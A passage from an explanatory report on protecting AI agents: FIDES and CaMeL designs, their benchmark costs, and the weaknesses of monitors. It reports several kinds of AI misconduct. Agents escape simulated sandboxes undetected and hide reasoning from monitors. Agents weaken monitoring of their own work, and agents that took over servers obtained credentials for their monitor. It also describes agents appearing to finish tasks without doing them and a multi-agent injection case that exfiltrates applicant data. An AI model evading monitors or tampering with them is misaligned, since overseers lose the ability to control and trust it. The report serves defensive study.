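Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each type. A text made from one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

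When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model summarise its contents in a second variable. The main model can also read the contents itself, but then the whole conversation counts as untrusted.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

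- An action with consequences, such as making a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the ticket case, the agent can write its summary without opening the ticket. If it opens the ticket and follows the planted sentence, the policy on consequences blocks the web request.

Some tasks depend on what a text contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email contains a meeting request. For these, the system can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on the answer.

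FIDES tracks data that an agent copies from place to place, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the data from those choices. Preventing this would require forbidding almost any outgoing action after the agent had read something confidential.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

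| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and FIDES' variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked.

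On average, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of the tasks without checks, and FIDES completed 50 percent with them. FIDES lost about 24 of those 34 points even when Costa and colleagues ran it without checks, so most of the loss came from the hiding, which GPT-4o handled badly, for example by confusing variable names. A better model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

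The perfect record against attacks is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company would have to decide which data to trust without knowing which types the next attack will use.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in its original evaluation as comparatively modest, but two other teams found that it completed about 30 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports this for GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *SecureClaw*'s developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. CaMeL's privileged model must write its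 program before any tool runs, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output, which AgentDojo doesn't supply.

Peters-Gill and colleagues added those descriptions and tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to others. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

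CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text on a typical task. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, avoids most of this extra computing by not having the model write a security plan. It completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. None of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 20 of 13,935 on CaMeL.

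### Teams of agents and agents that use screens

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator placed the summary in its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data. Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next.

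Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything that comes from a tool out of the instructions. Across five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra separation lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

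GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so for that model the test found a drawback and no benefit to adding one. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on a model's own resistance, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model that researchers have tested this way.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check to CaMeL that examines a whole plan before any of it runs. One of their examples is a security team's rule that an agent may not disconnect a computer without approval. A program tests every route through the plan. If a route breaks the rule, the program returns it to the model, which can then repair the plan. People can write the rules as ordinary sentences, which a language model translates into formal logic. A mistranslation would make the check approve the wrong plans, so the check again depends partly on a model's judgement.

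Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies both designs to these agents, but a fake cookie notice on a web page could still mislead the agent about where to click. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help when an attacker can make a button look like something else. Language models that checked the page had trouble catching fake notices without also blocking ordinary tasks.

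### Relying on statistics

Monitoring based on behavioural statistics has a clear advantage over a language model because it cannot be manipulated with persuasive wording. It also works without access to prompts, as Salesforce's monitoring does.

Statistical monitoring depends on harm being unusual, but a coding agent may do something new every hour for good reasons. A statistical score also can't establish whether anything was wrong with an unusual session, so somebody still has to find out what the user wanted. Statistics are a good way to choose which sessions to review, but they are not enough for attacks that imitate normal work.

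### Which harms each approach covers

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user as trustworthy, so by default they protect against planted instructions but not against the disgruntled employee. FIDES' policy on readers could stop the employee if the company has listed who may receive the keys. If the company enforces only the policy on untrusted text, FIDES allows the transfer because it treats every user request as intentional.

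CaMeL and FIDES may differ in whether they stop an agent that oversteps on its own. CaMeL would probably prevent this in the private repository example, because the agent commits to its plan before it learns that the ticket mentions a private repository. FIDES might not stop an agent from using the SSH key on its user's machine, because it lets the agent choose its actions as it goes and the key may well count as trusted data.

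| | The user intends harm | Someone planted an instruction | The agent oversteps by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model compares actions with the request | Only with added rules, because the actions match the request | Yes, unless the text also misleads the model | Yes, but models often misjudge how far permission extends |
| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Yes, for anything out of the agent's reach | Yes, for anything out of the agent's reach | Yes, for anything out of the agent's reach |
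| CaMeL and FIDES | Only where a policy limits who may receive the data | Yes, if the labels are right | Sometimes |
| Statistics on behaviour | If the actions are unusual | If the actions are unusual | If the actions are unusual |

Narrow permissions block the widest range of harmful actions, but only actions the agent never needs. If an agent must be able to delete files or send money, something else has to check whether its user wanted a particular deletion or payment. CaMeL can do this when the task is predictable enough to plan in advance. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to do it.

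### Hostile text in the monitor's input

A model that monitors an agent usually reads what the agent has read, so a sentence written to fool the agent may fool the monitor too. An attacker can also address the monitor directly, with a cover story like those in Azarafrooz's experiments. Anthropic guards against this by withholding tool results from auto mode's classifier, which sometimes leaves the classifier without information it needs.

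*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor that borrows CaMeL's division of roles, in which one component reads the untrusted content and another decides the verdict. The paper leaves this design out of its set of monitors, so its accuracy is an open question. There is also reason to expect the division to protect a monitor less than it protects an agent. Limiting the component that reads the content to a yes or no answer keeps an attacker from giving an agent new orders, but an attacker can still get past a monitor with a single false "no".

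The agent's own writing can mislead a monitor too. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Agents sometimes also write instructions to others. In a case OpenAI disclosed in March 2026, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began telling its supposed user to run commands, including one that deletes the folder of SSH keys.

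### Monitors that share the agent's faults

When OpenAI described its monitoring of coding agents, a reader asked why a company would use its latest model to watch that same model. If the model started to scheme, the reader wrote, it might not report itself. The monitor could also miss a problem without scheming, because it has the same training as the agent. Whatever leads the agent to treat an action as permitted could lead the monitor to do the same.

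An OpenAI researcher replied that the concern was fair and that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion. The researcher said OpenAI checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. The company still relies mainly on its strongest models, partly because the fault it sees most often is an obsession with finishing the task or appearing to finish it.

A monitor with that fault has no obvious reason to protect an agent, because its task is to find misbehaviour. But the fault also includes appearing to finish a task without doing so, and the monitor might return a plausible verdict without checking, much as the models in Elastic's test declared files safe without looking them up.

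Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of attacks will both miss 4 percent if their misses are independent, but 20 percent if they miss the same attacks. Older models from the same company fall between these cases, and another reader pointed out that small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones and could inherit their faults. Older models also tend to be weaker, and Ball and colleagues' proof gives a reason not to depend on a monitor with much less computing power than the agent.

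A model from another company would probably share fewer faults. Uber's system already combines models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI developer might not want to send its internal sessions to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own servers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms.

### The UK institute's findings on newer models

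Monitors often rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring this reasoning as an opportunity to look for the intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI once described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

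Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their work at AISI includes testing leading models before release. The Chinese news site ifeng reports the main results.

One test measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about six. If a plan is simple enough for a model to make without writing it down, such as stealing an SSH key, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning has no record of the plan to check.

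In another test, AISI told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Explicit instructions are the relevant case for prompt injection, because an attacker who plants a sentence in a ticket can also tell the agent not to mention it.

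AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of its runs overall. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs in that sandbox ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

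These results weaken the argument that it is acceptable for a monitor to miss a suspicious action because the agent's reasoning will reveal it. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but says monitoring remains worthwhile.

OpenAI's own tests showed a change in the same direction as AISI's. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI says the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. According to TNW (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

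### Testing again after each update

A monitor's error rates apply only to the combination of monitor and agent that was tested. If a company had measured its monitor on GPT-5.6 Sol and then moved its agents to Astra, its error rates would have been outdated and probably too low. The rates also become outdated when a provider replaces the model behind the monitor, which can happen without any change to the company's own software.

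Each new test of a monitor requires many attacks. If an update lowered a monitor's recall from 83 to 73 percent, a company would need about 270 attacks before the update and 270 different ones after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic's set of real overreach contained 52 cases. Using the same attacks both times reduces the number needed, but a fixed set gradually stops representing what attackers do.

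CaMeL and FIDES need less retesting when a company switches to a new model, because the code that checks the labels stays the same. The new model might complete more or fewer tasks, so the company would mainly have to retest whether the agent is still useful.

### Privacy of prompts

A monitor that compares actions with requests has to collect the requests, and employees may ask an agent for help with a letter about an illness or a complaint about a manager. The tickets and emails the agent reads also contain information about customers, who never agreed to have a security team read it. If a security vendor runs the monitor, as with CrowdStrike's collector for Claude Code, the text also leaves the company.

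The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Security is a recognised purpose, but how much text it requires is debatable. A company could have a model read each session as it happens and keep only the sessions it flags. That protects most employees, but the company can't later look for what the model missed by sampling unflagged sessions or searching old ones again with a better model.

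Salesforce's method and Uber's credential filter intrude less on privacy, but neither can detect a harmful request. Sandboxes and permissions work without a record of anyone's prompts. For a company that handles medical or legal work, that privacy may be a better reason to prefer them than their accuracy.

### Checking the monitor

Another language model can review a monitor's verdicts, but that model has to be checked too, so at some point a person has to compare the verdicts with known answers, either by reading a sample of sessions or by staging attacks. A monitor's developers tend to test it against attacks they have already thought of, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders. Rein and Kaufman published one such outside test, of OpenAI's monitoring, with METR in October 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

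Agents could still tamper with a monitor that was better at detecting intent, so they should not have permission to change its settings, stop it or edit its logs. Ordinary access controls can enforce this without interpreting language, and an event-based tool can raise an alert whenever the settings change. In the July break-in, the agents that took over OpenAI's servers obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.
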